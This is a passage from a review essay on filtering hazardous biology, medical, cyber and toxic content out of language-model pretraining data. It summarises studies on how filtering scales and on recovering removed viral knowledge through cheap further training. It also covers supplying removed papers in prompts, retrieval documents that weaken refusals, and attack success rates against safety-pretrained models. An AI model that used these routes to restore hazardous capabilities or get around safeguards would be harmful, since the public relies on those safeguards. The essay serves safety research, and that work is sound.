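Shared skills are harder to divide. In one of the experiments on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the core could learn from stories on the restricted topics. Letting it always learn from them, rather than never, raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.89 for removed topics and from 0.88 to 1.04 for topics the model was supposed to keep. Performance on ordinary stories improved too. What the core learned from the restricted stories helped on every topic, including the ones the researchers wanted to remove.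 A developer can choose a setting in between, but no setting improved performance on the kept topics without also restoring some performance on the removed ones.

### Benign text that implies a hazardous fact

All three methods act on text labelled hazardous, or on text that resembles it. None of them deals with benign text from which a model could work out the hazardous fact, as in the example of Mount Fuji's crater. A token-level filter would leave the sentences about the crater in the corpus. With gradient masking or modules, a model would learn them in the part of the network the developer keeps.

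Labelling those sentences as hazardous would remove the benign knowledge in them. Absorption would not prevent this loss, because if it drew such sentences into the deletable parameters, the developer would delete the harmless facts along with the hazardous ones.

Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate hazardous capabilities from wanted ones when the two overlap substantially. Anthropic makes the same point about its own work. It hasn't used the modules in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

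## Does filtering get weaker or stronger as models grow?

Larger models generally learn more from the same text, which could make filtering either less or more effective. It could become less effective if a large model learns a subject from the few hazardous documents that slip through, or pieces it together from related text. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which need fewer examples to learn something, will require increasingly extensive filtering. But an unfiltered model also learns more from hazardous text as it grows, so removing that text could leave a large filtered model further behind its unfiltered counterpart. For example, removing a specialist virology paper may make little difference to a small model, which would have learned little from it, but a large model would have absorbed the details.

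Both effects can operate at once, and a simple formula shows how they combine:

deficit = gain from the removed text × (1 − share of that gain the filtered model gets elsewhere)

The deficit is how far a filtered model falls short of an unfiltered model of the same size. Suppose the removed text would add 10 points to a small model's test score, and the filtered version recovers 20% of those points from other text. The deficit is 8 points. In a larger model, the removed text would add 20 points. The deficit grows to 12 points if the filtered version recovers 40% of them, but shrinks to 6 if it recovers 70%.

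### Measuring the deficit in training compute

Rathi and Radford tested this by filtering medicine out of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They expressed the deficit as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

To find the second quantity, they trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted loss against training compute, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, which gives the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach a given loss.

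A straight line on such a plot means loss falls as a power of compute, L = a × C^(−α). On medical text, the filtered models had a smaller exponent, β, so they improved more slowly as compute increased. Setting the two losses equal shows that the slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1 − β/α). If β is half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times as large. If the exponents were equal, the slowdown would be the same at every size.

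The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filter, reaching 7,000-fold for token removal and 30-fold for document filtering in the largest models. Rathi and Radford also plot results for biology but don't state a slowdown for it. The largest models' biology exam scores fell only slightly.

The figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extrapolating below the smallest model the researchers trained, which makes it less reliable. They increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would therefore have about 22 million parameters, but the smallest in the series had 61 million. The figure for document filtering corresponds to a model of about 330 million parameters, well within the range they trained.

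Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to a large multiple of compute. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore doesn't mean that the model has 7,000 times less medical knowledge. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, chosen only for illustration, a loss 10% higher corresponds to a slowdown of about 7, and a loss 56% higher to one of about 7,000.

The trend is also measured only in loss. The researchers report medical exam results only for the largest model size, because the smaller models scored too low to be informative, even without a filter. And although the slowdown rises with size, filtered models still get better at predicting medical text as they grow, but more slowly than unfiltered models do. A large filtered model could therefore be more dangerous than a small unfiltered one.

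Roland and colleagues found a similar trend in filtered and modular language models of up to 5 billion parameters. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous subject from a few examples that the filter missed. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Biological models trained without viruses

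Some developers already filter the training data of models that learn from DNA or protein sequences. The developers of Evo 2, which was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi). *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing such models, reports that this exclusion weakened Evo 2's performance on human viruses. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on another biological model, reports that the developers of the protein model ESM3-open removed viral sequences and select agents (organisms and toxins under special legal control).

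Some information about the missing viruses may survive this kind of filtering. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters. Its direct predictions about mutations in human viruses had a correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Predictions based on its internal states reached about 0.16, similar to a protein model trained without a filter. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that Evo 2 learned relevant knowledge despite the filtering. But much of the signal may have another source, since a general language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences reached about 0.10 in the same test. All these correlations are modest, and a test of one model size can't show whether the signal grows with scale.

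We also don't know how well Evo 2 would have done if its developers had left the viruses in the training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues made that comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), the most direct test so far of how a filter's effect changes with model size.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. ESM-2, a family of open protein models from Meta, learns by predicting hidden letters from the rest of the string. Maiwald and colleagues used its design to train models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens, so differences in the amount of training don't affect the comparison between sizes.

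They compared an unfiltered corpus of 49.5 million sequences with four filtered versions, each of which removes everything that the narrower ones below it remove:

| Proteins removed | Number of sequences | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All viruses and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

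The close relatives, or homologues, are about 1.9 million non-viral proteins whose sequences resemble those of viral proteins. They are this study's nearest equivalent to benign text that contains a hazardous fact.

Protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so the researchers didn't need a classifier to identify viral sequences. This largely removes labelling errors and leaves the question of what a model can learn from the data that a filter correctly keeps.

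### The viral deficit at five sizes

The table shows how much filtering raised the loss on viral proteins the models hadn't seen. The last column gives the share of the wider filter's effect that disappeared with the narrower filter, which left the relatives in the corpus.

| Parameters | Extra viral loss without viruses (nats) | Extra viral loss without viruses or relatives (nats) | Share that the relatives made up |
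|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.007 | none measurable |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 | none measurable |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 | 14% |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 | 22% |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 | 33% |

The deficit grew at every step, but the last column suggests that larger models were also better at filling gaps from related material. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's benefit from the viruses and relatives together grew by about 60%. The share of that benefit that the relatives alone could supply rose from 22% to 33%. The value of the removed data grew faster than the models' ability to replace it, so filtering became more effective overall. This balance may not hold in much larger models.

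The deficit also grew with model size in the other two tests. In one, the models ranked mutations by how much they would affect a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory results. Removing all viruses from the training data made no significant difference in models of up to 150 million parameters, but it lowered the average correlation by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. In the other test, the researchers used the models' internal states to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Filtering lowered accuracy on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion.

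Filtered models still got better at viral tasks as they grew, but less than unfiltered models did. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models' correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196. Models trained without viruses gained 0.071, or 36% as much (uncertainty range 13% to 60%). On non-viral mutations, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

Filtering changed the average loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. This is strong evidence that filtering did no broad damage, but the average could hide damage to the non-viral proteins most similar to viral ones. These relatives make up about 4% of the non-viral sequences in the corpus. If they make up a similar share of the test, a 0.15-nat increase in their loss would raise the average by only 0.006 nats, which is within the range measured for the widest filter. The all-virus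 filter kept these relatives, so the concern applies mainly to the filter that had the largest effect.

Each model was trained only once, because pretraining is expensive, so some of the differences between sizes in the table could be due to chance. All the models also share one architecture. But they were trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, so the results may underestimate the effect. On a separate set of test proteins, the extra viral loss from the widest filter at 650 million parameters rose throughout training, from 0.058 nats at the first measurement to 0.147 at the last.

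### Where the damage falls

A narrow filter gave most of the benefit of a much broader one. At 650 million parameters, removing only the viruses that infect humans, about one sequence in 900, raised the average viral loss by 0.102 nats. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences and raised it by 0.161 nats.

This is partly because most of the damage comes from one family of viruses, Retroviridae, which includes HIV. In the largest model trained without viruses, this family accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in viral loss, excluding families with fewer than 20 test sequences, but made up only 18% of the viral test sequences. If that 77.5% share holds for the whole test, the loss rose by roughly 0.75 nats on Retroviridae and only about 0.05 on all the others.

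Maiwald and colleagues found that the unfiltered models predicted Retroviridae better than any other family. Across families, filtering tended to worsen predictions most where the unfiltered model had predicted well. This fits the idea that a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned.

The pattern was similar for mutations. Correlations on the six Retroviridae datasets fell by 0.342 on average, which leaves an average fall of about 0.07 across the other 25 viral datasets. Retroviridae was the only family where the researchers could be confident of a decline.

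The viral average alone could therefore mislead a developer about the viruses that matter most. Removing all viruses from the training data raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss by only 0.070 nats on proteins from viruses on official biosecurity control lists, compared with 0.361 nats on those from other human-infecting viruses, which are mainly Retroviridae. The filter removed the listed viruses' sequences too, so the smaller increase may mean that the unfiltered model had learned less about them.

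The concentration in one family also weakens the evidence that filtering becomes more effective with size, because the rising average could largely reflect what larger models learn about Retroviridae. The folding test is less exposed to this problem because the researchers kept only one representative from each group of similar proteins, which makes it hard for one family to dominate. The deficit still grew with model size in that test.

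The damage also stayed mostly within the families that a filter removed. When the researchers filtered out only the viruses that infect humans or other eukaryotes, the 650-million-parameter model did only slightly worse on most of the remaining viral families. The few large drops were in families with too few test sequences for reliable estimates. This helps anyone who wants to remove a narrow group of viruses without harming research on others. It also suggests that models need a family's own data to predict it well.

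### The cost of restoring viral knowledge

Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on the removed sequences could restore almost all the lost performance. The most expensive group to restore was unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Bringing a 3-billion-parameter model back to the unfiltered model's loss on this group cost between $47 and $79 in rented computing time, compared with about $15 at 650 million parameters and less than $2 at 150 million. At 650 million parameters, recovery cost at most $2 for human-infecting viruses outside the biosecurity lists and $4 to $6 for listed viruses other than influenza A.

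These figures leave out the cost of finding suitable data. That cost is low for viral proteins, because most of the sequences are public, but it might be much higher for someone trying to restore hazardous knowledge to a language model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for one of EleutherAI's recovery runs would cost about $50, although the filtered models still hadn't fully caught up with unfiltered ones by the end.

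The researchers think the cost of restoration could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. As model size grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the cost for the most expensive group rose 30- to 80-fold. If that trend continued, restoring the same group in a model 100 times larger than their largest would cost very roughly $10,000 to $70,000. That might deter an individual but would hardly stop a well-funded organization, and extrapolating this far could easily be wrong.

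Maiwald and colleagues disagree with Rathi and Radford about how much further training larger models need to recover filtered knowledge. As models grew, recovery required a smaller fraction of the original training in the medical experiment but a larger fraction in the protein experiment. A shrinking fraction would make a filter relatively easier to undo in a large model.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups chose the length of training. Rathi and Radford trained their largest model on about 30 times as much text as their smallest, so recovery could take a smaller fraction of the training tokens even if it took more tokens in total. In the protein study, all models trained on the same number of tokens, so a smaller fraction always means fewer tokens.

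The protein result is also less certain at the largest size. For the group that took the most compute to recover, the 3-billion-parameter model needed between 3 and 6 times as much recovery compute as the 650-million-parameter one. But it uses 4.1 times as much compute per token, so it may not have needed more tokens. The increase is clearer between the smaller models. The researchers had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens because they learn faster. The larger models did improve more quickly, but they also started further behind.

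In another experiment, the researchers further trained the largest filtered model using only laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, and then tested it on viral proteins. Its average correlation rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The original unfiltered model had scored about 0.257, so the training closed 63% of the gap. On a second set of viral tests, which shared no proteins with the first, it closed 33%.

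These percentages make the filter look weaker than it was, because the same training also improved the unfiltered model. When both models received it, the gap between them on the first test narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091. The non-viral measurements probably taught both models how to judge mutations in general, without replacing much of what the filtered model had missed about viruses. But someone using the filtered model still gets its improved performance, regardless of how well an unfiltered model would do. Even if a filter removes every viral sequence, the model can still learn a useful skill from other data and apply it to viruses.

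### Larger models and more entangled subjects

"Filtering scales" may mean that filtering keeps working in larger models or in more entangled subjects. The experiments mainly test the first claim. Rathi and Radford filtered out medical knowledge at every model size, and Maiwald and colleagues filtered out viral proteins. Neither group repeated its experiment on increasingly entangled subjects.

The distinction matters because entanglement lets a model use benign text to recover a larger share of the gain it loses to filtering. If hardly any benign text helps with a subject, that share will probably stay low at every model size, and the filtered model's deficit should grow as unfiltered models learn more. If a lot of benign text helps, the share could start high and rise further as models get better at using it. Filtering might then become less effective as models grow, even though it becomes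 more effective for medicine and viral proteins.

The protein study partly tested entanglement by comparing models trained with and without data on the viruses' relatives. Keeping this data reduced the deficit by a third in the largest model, but had no measurable effect on it in the two smallest. This is the clearest sign so far that benign data can become more useful for filling gaps as models grow. But the study compared only two levels of overlap, and the deficit increased with model size at both.

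The models predicted laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein's stability, or whether it holds its shape, and its fitness, or how well it does its job. In the two largest models, filtering did less damage to predictions of viral stability than of viral fitness. Stability probably depends more on principles common to all proteins, whereas fitness in a virus depends more on what that virus needs to do. Maiwald and colleagues think the result is consistent with some kinds of prediction transferring better from non-viral proteins. The evidence is thin, because only six of the viral datasets in the main benchmark measured stability, and they may also have differed in difficulty from the fitness datasets.

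Proteins may also be less entangled than written knowledge. A bacterial protein can resemble a viral one but can't describe it, as text can. A virology textbook can explain a virus in terms that also apply to harmless ones, and a review article can summarise a paper that the filter removed. The finding that damage stayed within the filtered families may not carry over to language models, because text about one virus can contain knowledge about another.

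## Can a model work out or look up what was removed?

A filter controls only what a model reads during pretraining. The model may still infer the removed knowledge from the text the filter left in, as with Mount Fuji's crater, or get it later from a prompt or a search tool.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses the term out-of-context reasoning for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in its context (the prompt and whatever the model has written so far). For example, a model asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born might immediately answer "Camilo José Cela". It has presumably combined two facts internally, because it never wrote down the year 1989.

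The reasoning can also take place during training. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*, with censored training data in mind. They gave five real cities made-up names such as "City 50337" and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about how far each one was from well-known cities. One statement said that City 50337 was 16,900 km from Sydney. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a close neighbour wouldn't reveal the answer. No single statement identified City 50337, but together the distances fit only Paris.

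After training on about 5,000 statements per city, the model named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food. When the researchers put up to 200 statements in the prompt instead and didn't let the model reason in writing, it essentially failed, so it had probably worked out the cities during training rather than when it was asked.

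This resembles inferring a hazardous fact from benign text, but it was easier because GPT-3.5 had already been trained on a lot of text about Paris and only had to work out that the new name referred to it. A filtered model would have to infer a fact that its training text never stated. In another experiment, which comes closer to that, the model saw pairs of inputs and outputs from unknown arithmetic functions. It could often write down the formula, even one with an unusual constant such as x + 883, but it struggled with more complex formulas.

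Treutlein and colleagues also built their training sets specifically for each task. In a real corpus, the hints would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents, although the researchers note that more varied text might also help models connect them. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety.

An inferred fact may also be wrong. *Generalization or Hallucination?* reports experiments on five language models and argues that sound and false inferences both come from the same tendency to associate concepts, whether or not the concepts are causally related. A filtered model might therefore fill a gap with an error stated as fact, and a user who doesn't know the subject would have trouble noticing it.

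### Whether larger models infer more

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. On three of these it was no better at the training task, so it seems to have inferred more from the same evidence. But the two models may have differed in design and training method as well as size, and the researchers called for more careful experiments.

More recent work gives a less consistent picture. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented eight entities with nonsense names and grouped them into nested categories, like species in a family tree. They mixed sentences about these entities into the continued pretraining of models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The sentences gave one entity a property that they never mentioned for its closest relative. The researchers then measured how readily each model extended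 the property to that relative:

induction advantage = log-probability that the relative has this property − average log-probability that it has properties of more distant entities

A person who hears that robins have a certain bone will expect it in sparrows more than in whales, and a positive score means the model behaves the same way.

Given the same amount of text about the entities, larger models scored lower. They memorised the stated facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suspect that this left them with less need to learn the categories. However, a model scored higher if it had done more ordinary pretraining before it was trained on the new entities. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the two effects work against each other, and the experiment doesn't show which is stronger.

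If a filter removed text about one virus but kept text about its relatives, a model could use this kind of inference to guess what the removed virus has in common with them. It would have much less basis for guessing what makes that virus different, which may be the hazardous part.

Models find it hard to combine even two facts they know well if they can't write out their reasoning. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then asked questions such as when a person's closest friend was born, which requires recalling who the friend is and then the friend's birthday. For people whose facts never appeared in combination during pretraining, the models got 1% to 2% of these questions right, even when they recalled the separate facts 97% of the time. Accuracy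 stayed at about 1% as the models grew from 124 million to 774 million parameters, but it reached 76% for people whose facts had also appeared in combination during pretraining.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports the same failure in two much larger models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after researchers fine-tuned them on both facts. The models could succeed when one fact was real and the other was invented. Real facts may be easier to combine because they appear in many different contexts during pretraining. If so, filtering would be less effective, because the benign text a filter keeps is full of such facts.

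These failures are also less reassuring than they look, because many current models do write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that remembers the crater on Mount Fuji and knows how craters form can combine the two facts in its written reasoning. None of these experiments measures how that ability changes as filtered models get larger. The protein study comes closest, because related sequences became more useful as its models got larger, but those models predict amino acids and don't reason in writing.

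### From one fact to a whole procedure

Rebuilding a long technical procedure is much harder than identifying a city. A procedure has many details that must be in the right order and fit together, and ordinary text may contain little about some of them. Someone who has read a lot about yeast but never seen a recipe could infer that dough needs time to rise, but could hardly infer how long a particular bakery leaves its sourdough, or at what temperature.

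The existing experiments suggest that models become less reliable as a task requires more inference. When Treutlein and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to apply one inferred function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%, compared with 20% when it added or subtracted functions. This was a fairly generous test, because the model had practised such combinations with other functions. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested even simpler relations, such as "equal to" and "less than", and found that performance changed with the complexity of the task.

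It seems that nobody has published an experiment in which a filtered language model reconstructed technical knowledge that its filter had removed. Casper and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from approved data in practice. In the protein study, training a filtered model on permitted measurements improved its predictions about viruses, but the model seems to have gained a general skill rather than the missing knowledge. Inference might also partly explain why EleutherAI's filtered models stayed above chance on multiple-choice questions, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of documents the filter missed and cues in the answer options.

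The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that a model can't work out what was removed, because researchers have mostly filtered small models, which are poorly suited to long written reasoning. A capable enough model could in principle work out any existing technology, since people once did. But people relied largely on experiments, and a model that only reasons from text would have to guess results that they could measure. This limit matters less if the model can run simulations or its user can test its guesses.

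### Giving the model the missing text

A user who has the relevant document can put it in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to infer what was removed. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even after exact unlearning, which leaves a model as it would have been without the data, the model can use the same knowledge when it reappears in a prompt. The paper concludes that developers would still need to filter content while the model is in use.

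EleutherAI tested this on its filtered models. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts from the collection of hazardous biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about them. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They gave each model a closed-book version of the test, with only the questions and answer choices, and an open-book version that also included the abstracts.

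The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well on the open-book test. Filtering had kept the facts out of their weights, but they could still use the facts when the test provided them.

Adding circuit breaking made filtered models less able to answer correctly, even when the abstract was in the prompt. This makes sense because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes text on the hazardous subject, whether the facts come from the weights or the prompt. The same disruption would presumably hinder a vaccine researcher who wanted help with a paper. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplying the text.

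Ordinary refusal training may not make up for this weakness of filtering. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tested released models, including ones from the Qwen and Ministral families, on unsafe questions with and without accompanying documents from relatively safe sources such as Wikipedia. The models gave unsafe answers most often when one of the documents contained the harmful answer, and least often when the documents were irrelevant. A Qwen model that was the third safest without documents became the least safe with relevant ones. The benchmark measures what models are willing to say, not what they know, so it doesn't test filtering directly. But it suggests that a model may be less likely to refuse when a document gives it the knowledge that filtering removed.

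### Do search tools make filtering pointless?

Even if a filter removed all hazardous knowledge from a model, the model could still use a search tool to find a paper, read it and help someone apply it. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model not to help, or use an output classifier to block the answer. But a safeguard that could do this reliably should also stop an unfiltered model from giving the same help, so the filter would add nothing. Jerry Wei expected filtering to become less effective partly because of the growing use of search tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, also notes that tools such as online search limit what any safeguard built in during training can guarantee.

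Filtering is redundant only if the other safeguards either work completely or fail completely. If a classifier misses one hazardous answer in 20, it still matters whether the model had the knowledge to give that answer. If the model has to search, the developer also has more chances to notice misuse, because the search query and the retrieved document pass through the developer's systems before the answer does.

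For open-weight models, the claim fails for a simpler reason. The filter may be the only safeguard left, but anyone who runs the model can give it any document unobserved.

EleutherAI replies that if a search tool can find the hazardous text, a person could use that tool without the model, and the model would probably add little. The argument applies equally to open-weight and closed models, but it is more convincing for a simple fact than for help using what the search finds. A model with tools can read a hundred papers, explain the unfamiliar terms and pick out the result that fits the user's problem, which a novice with a search engine would find very difficult. This kind of help made O'Brien more doubtful about filtering.

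EleutherAI suggests that a company running a closed model could take advantage of the open-book result by connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use papers for trusted users only. A vaccine researcher could then work with the papers, while the public would use the filtered model without the database. The company would also have to keep ordinary web search from returning the same material.

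This arrangement doesn't work for open-weight models, since users can attach their own databases. The only remaining control is over access to the documents. For example, people must register before they can download the collection of papers behind WMDP-Bio, and EleutherAI chose not to release the text its filters had removed. These restrictions apply no matter which model someone uses. But they can't withdraw papers that are already public, so they mostly prevent people from getting a collection that has already been found and selected for them.

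A model may also need background knowledge to understand what it reads. If a filter had removed all medical knowledge and a user supplied a paper on a heart drug, the model could probably repeat the paper's dose. But it would need knowledge that the paper takes for granted to judge whether the result applies to a patient with kidney disease. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model, which described a cold as a lack of heat, would presumably misunderstand much of the paper.

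EleutherAI's test can't show how much this matters, because the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. It mainly measures whether a model can find an answer in a short passage. The case for filtering would be considerably stronger if filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions that require both a paper and the background knowledge to understand it.

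Even then, the protection would depend on how much the filter removed. A narrow filter takes out the hazardous papers but leaves nearly everything a model needs to understand them. Broadening the filter makes a supplied paper harder to use but also removes more benign knowledge.

Missing background would also hinder users of open-weight models, at least at first. But much of it is textbook material, which a determined user could put in the prompt or train the model on. Training takes considerably more effort than pasting in an abstract, though.

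## Does the answer change for cyber security and for harmful behaviour?

Filtering suits biology and medicine fairly well because much of the material to be removed is factual and has its own vocabulary. Cyber security depends more on skills that a model can learn from ordinary programming text. Harmful behaviour, such as writing abusive text or going along with a dangerous request, may need hardly any special knowledge.

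### Why ordinary code teaches both attack and defence

A programming course that teaches students to check the length of user input has to explain what can go wrong without the check. Students therefore learn both to prevent a common kind of flaw and to recognise programs that have it. Security notices have the same double use, because they describe a flaw to persuade people to install the fix. Even an unexplained fix can show an attentive reader where the flaw was.

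A filter could remove the notices, and perhaps the lesson. But attackers look for places where a program does something its author didn't intend. Programmers do the same whenever they fix a bug, so a model can still learn to find them from the ordinary code that developers want to keep.

Missing facts are also easier to replace in software than in biology. Much of what an attacker or defender needs to know is in the program itself, which a user can put in the prompt. EleutherAI's filtered models did well when a test supplied the facts in the prompt. A model with software tools can also run the program to check its guesses, whereas a biologist would need a laboratory. Even an unfiltered model has to look up flaws discovered after the developer collected the corpus. Developers also train models on programming tasks during post-training, and filtering the corpus doesn't affect that training.

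The knowledge needed for attack and defence doesn't overlap completely, though. Finding and repairing a flaw usually takes fewer steps than turning it into a working attack, and the extra steps may depend on specialised knowledge that appears mainly in text about attacks. If so, a filter could remove that knowledge and leave a model that still repairs software well. The model would be less useful to security professionals, however, because they sometimes have to demonstrate an attack before anyone will fix the flaw.

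### An experiment that withheld security papers

Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate dangerous knowledge from benign knowledge. Roland and colleagues provide some evidence, because they trained filtered models from scratch to compare with their modular model, and security was among the subjects they removed from the corpus.

The security text consisted of academic papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. Every model still trained on about 60 times as much ordinary code as security text. Filtering made the models worse at predicting the withheld subjects and had little effect on everything else. As the researchers turned up the modular model's security module, the model's performance on security papers rose to about the unfiltered model's level, while its performance on general text, including code, stayed the same.

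A developer can therefore make a model worse at predicting security papers without obvious harm to its knowledge of ordinary code. This is only weak evidence about hacking ability, because Roland and colleagues measured only loss, and a model could predict research papers badly and still be good at finding flaws in programs. Their main comparison also averages over the withheld subjects, so the average effect could be large because of virology even if the effect on security is small. The security papers also cover much more than hacking. One sentence the researchers chose to illustrate the effect is about making a machine-learning model misclassify its inputs, which has little to do with breaking into computers.

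Roland and colleagues also withheld a single programming language, Lisp. This comes closer to removing a programming ability, but Lisp looks so different from most languages that a model may predict it badly even though it has learned the ideas behind it. Attackers and defenders use the same languages and often study the same code. The researchers also don't know whether post-training would reinforce or erode the separation, which matters especially for a skill that developers keep teaching at that stage.

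O'Brien wrote in 2025 that he wanted to find out whether filtering could remove a model's offensive cyber knowledge without harming its other software engineering abilities. He thought this might be difficult, but he had thought the same about biology.

### Can toxic text make a model easier to control?

Many developers filter insults, slurs and other toxic text out of their training data, assuming that a model trained on less abuse will produce less of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that filtering can backfire once post-training is taken into account. A model that has seen little toxic text may not represent toxicity as a distinct concept, which makes toxicity harder to suppress without affecting something else.

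They first tested the idea on a tiny artificial model. A language model can represent a feature of its text, such as toxicity, as a direction in its internal state. When a model has more features than dimensions, some of the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement too, but they mean something inside the model, not in the corpus:

entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

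Each v is a direction of length 1. A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. The toy model had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, so the average entanglement could not fall below 0.43. When one group of features was rare in the training data, it was much more entangled than the other features. As the researchers added more examples of the rare group, its entanglement fell towards the other features' average of around 0.8.

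They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and they trained each version twice. More 4chan text made the models consistently better at recognising toxic statements, and a moderate amount also raised their MMLU scores.

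To see how clearly the models represented toxicity, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each attention head, using 8,960 labelled statements. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. The 4chan model also had more heads with high accuracy, which matters more than the average because the researchers' steering method adjusts only 30 heads.

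The method, called inference-time intervention, shifts the model's internal state away from toxicity as it generates text. Without steering, models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data grew. With steering, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none, although the benefit reversed at higher shares. Li and colleagues report that this approach balanced low toxicity and general ability better than other methods, but they don't recommend a share as high as 25%.

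Some of the improvement may have come from more training, since the model with the most 4chan text saw 25.7 billion tokens and the one without any saw 20.1 billion. That could help explain the higher MMLU scores, but it is a less natural explanation for the clearer representation of toxicity. The result is more useful to a company that runs its own model than to an open-weight developer, because anyone who downloads the weights can switch off the steering, which leaves a model more toxic than one trained on clean text.

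### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, agree that deletion alone can discard something useful, but they kept the filter and added to it. They trained a classifier for a corpus of 600 billion tokens, using 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. A prompted language model also scored each text for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher of the two scores to miss as little harmful text as possible.

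They then had another model rewrite harmful pages in a safer context, which produced about 100 billion tokens. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and turned those dialogues into educational articles. They also marked harmful passages with a special tag, so that the finished model could avoid continuations likely to lead to that tag.

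Together, these measures reduced the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%. Standard benchmark scores didn't fall, although the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. The drop in attack success resulted from all the measures combined, so it can't be credited to filtering.

*Deep Ignorance* provides a separate test of the filtering. EleutherAI and its partners took two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Both had already been instruction-trained. The researchers tried several kinds of attack and had GPT-4o grade the answers to 250 harmful requests that they had not used in the attacks.

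The two models had similar general abilities. The filtered one was only slightly more resistant to further training on harmful examples, but substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit breaking protected the models well, although in biology it had failed quickly under further training. The researchers warn that results from models this small may not hold for larger ones, and they compared only one filtered model with one unfiltered one.

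Developers may not need to remove much text to change a model's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to the corpus improved a model's tendencies before post-training, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. This method doesn't obviously require filtering the rest of the corpus for alignment. Filtering may still help with behaviour, but developers have an alternative there that they lack for hazardous facts, since EleutherAI's attempt to displace such facts with false documents failed.

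### Are facts easier to filter than behaviour?

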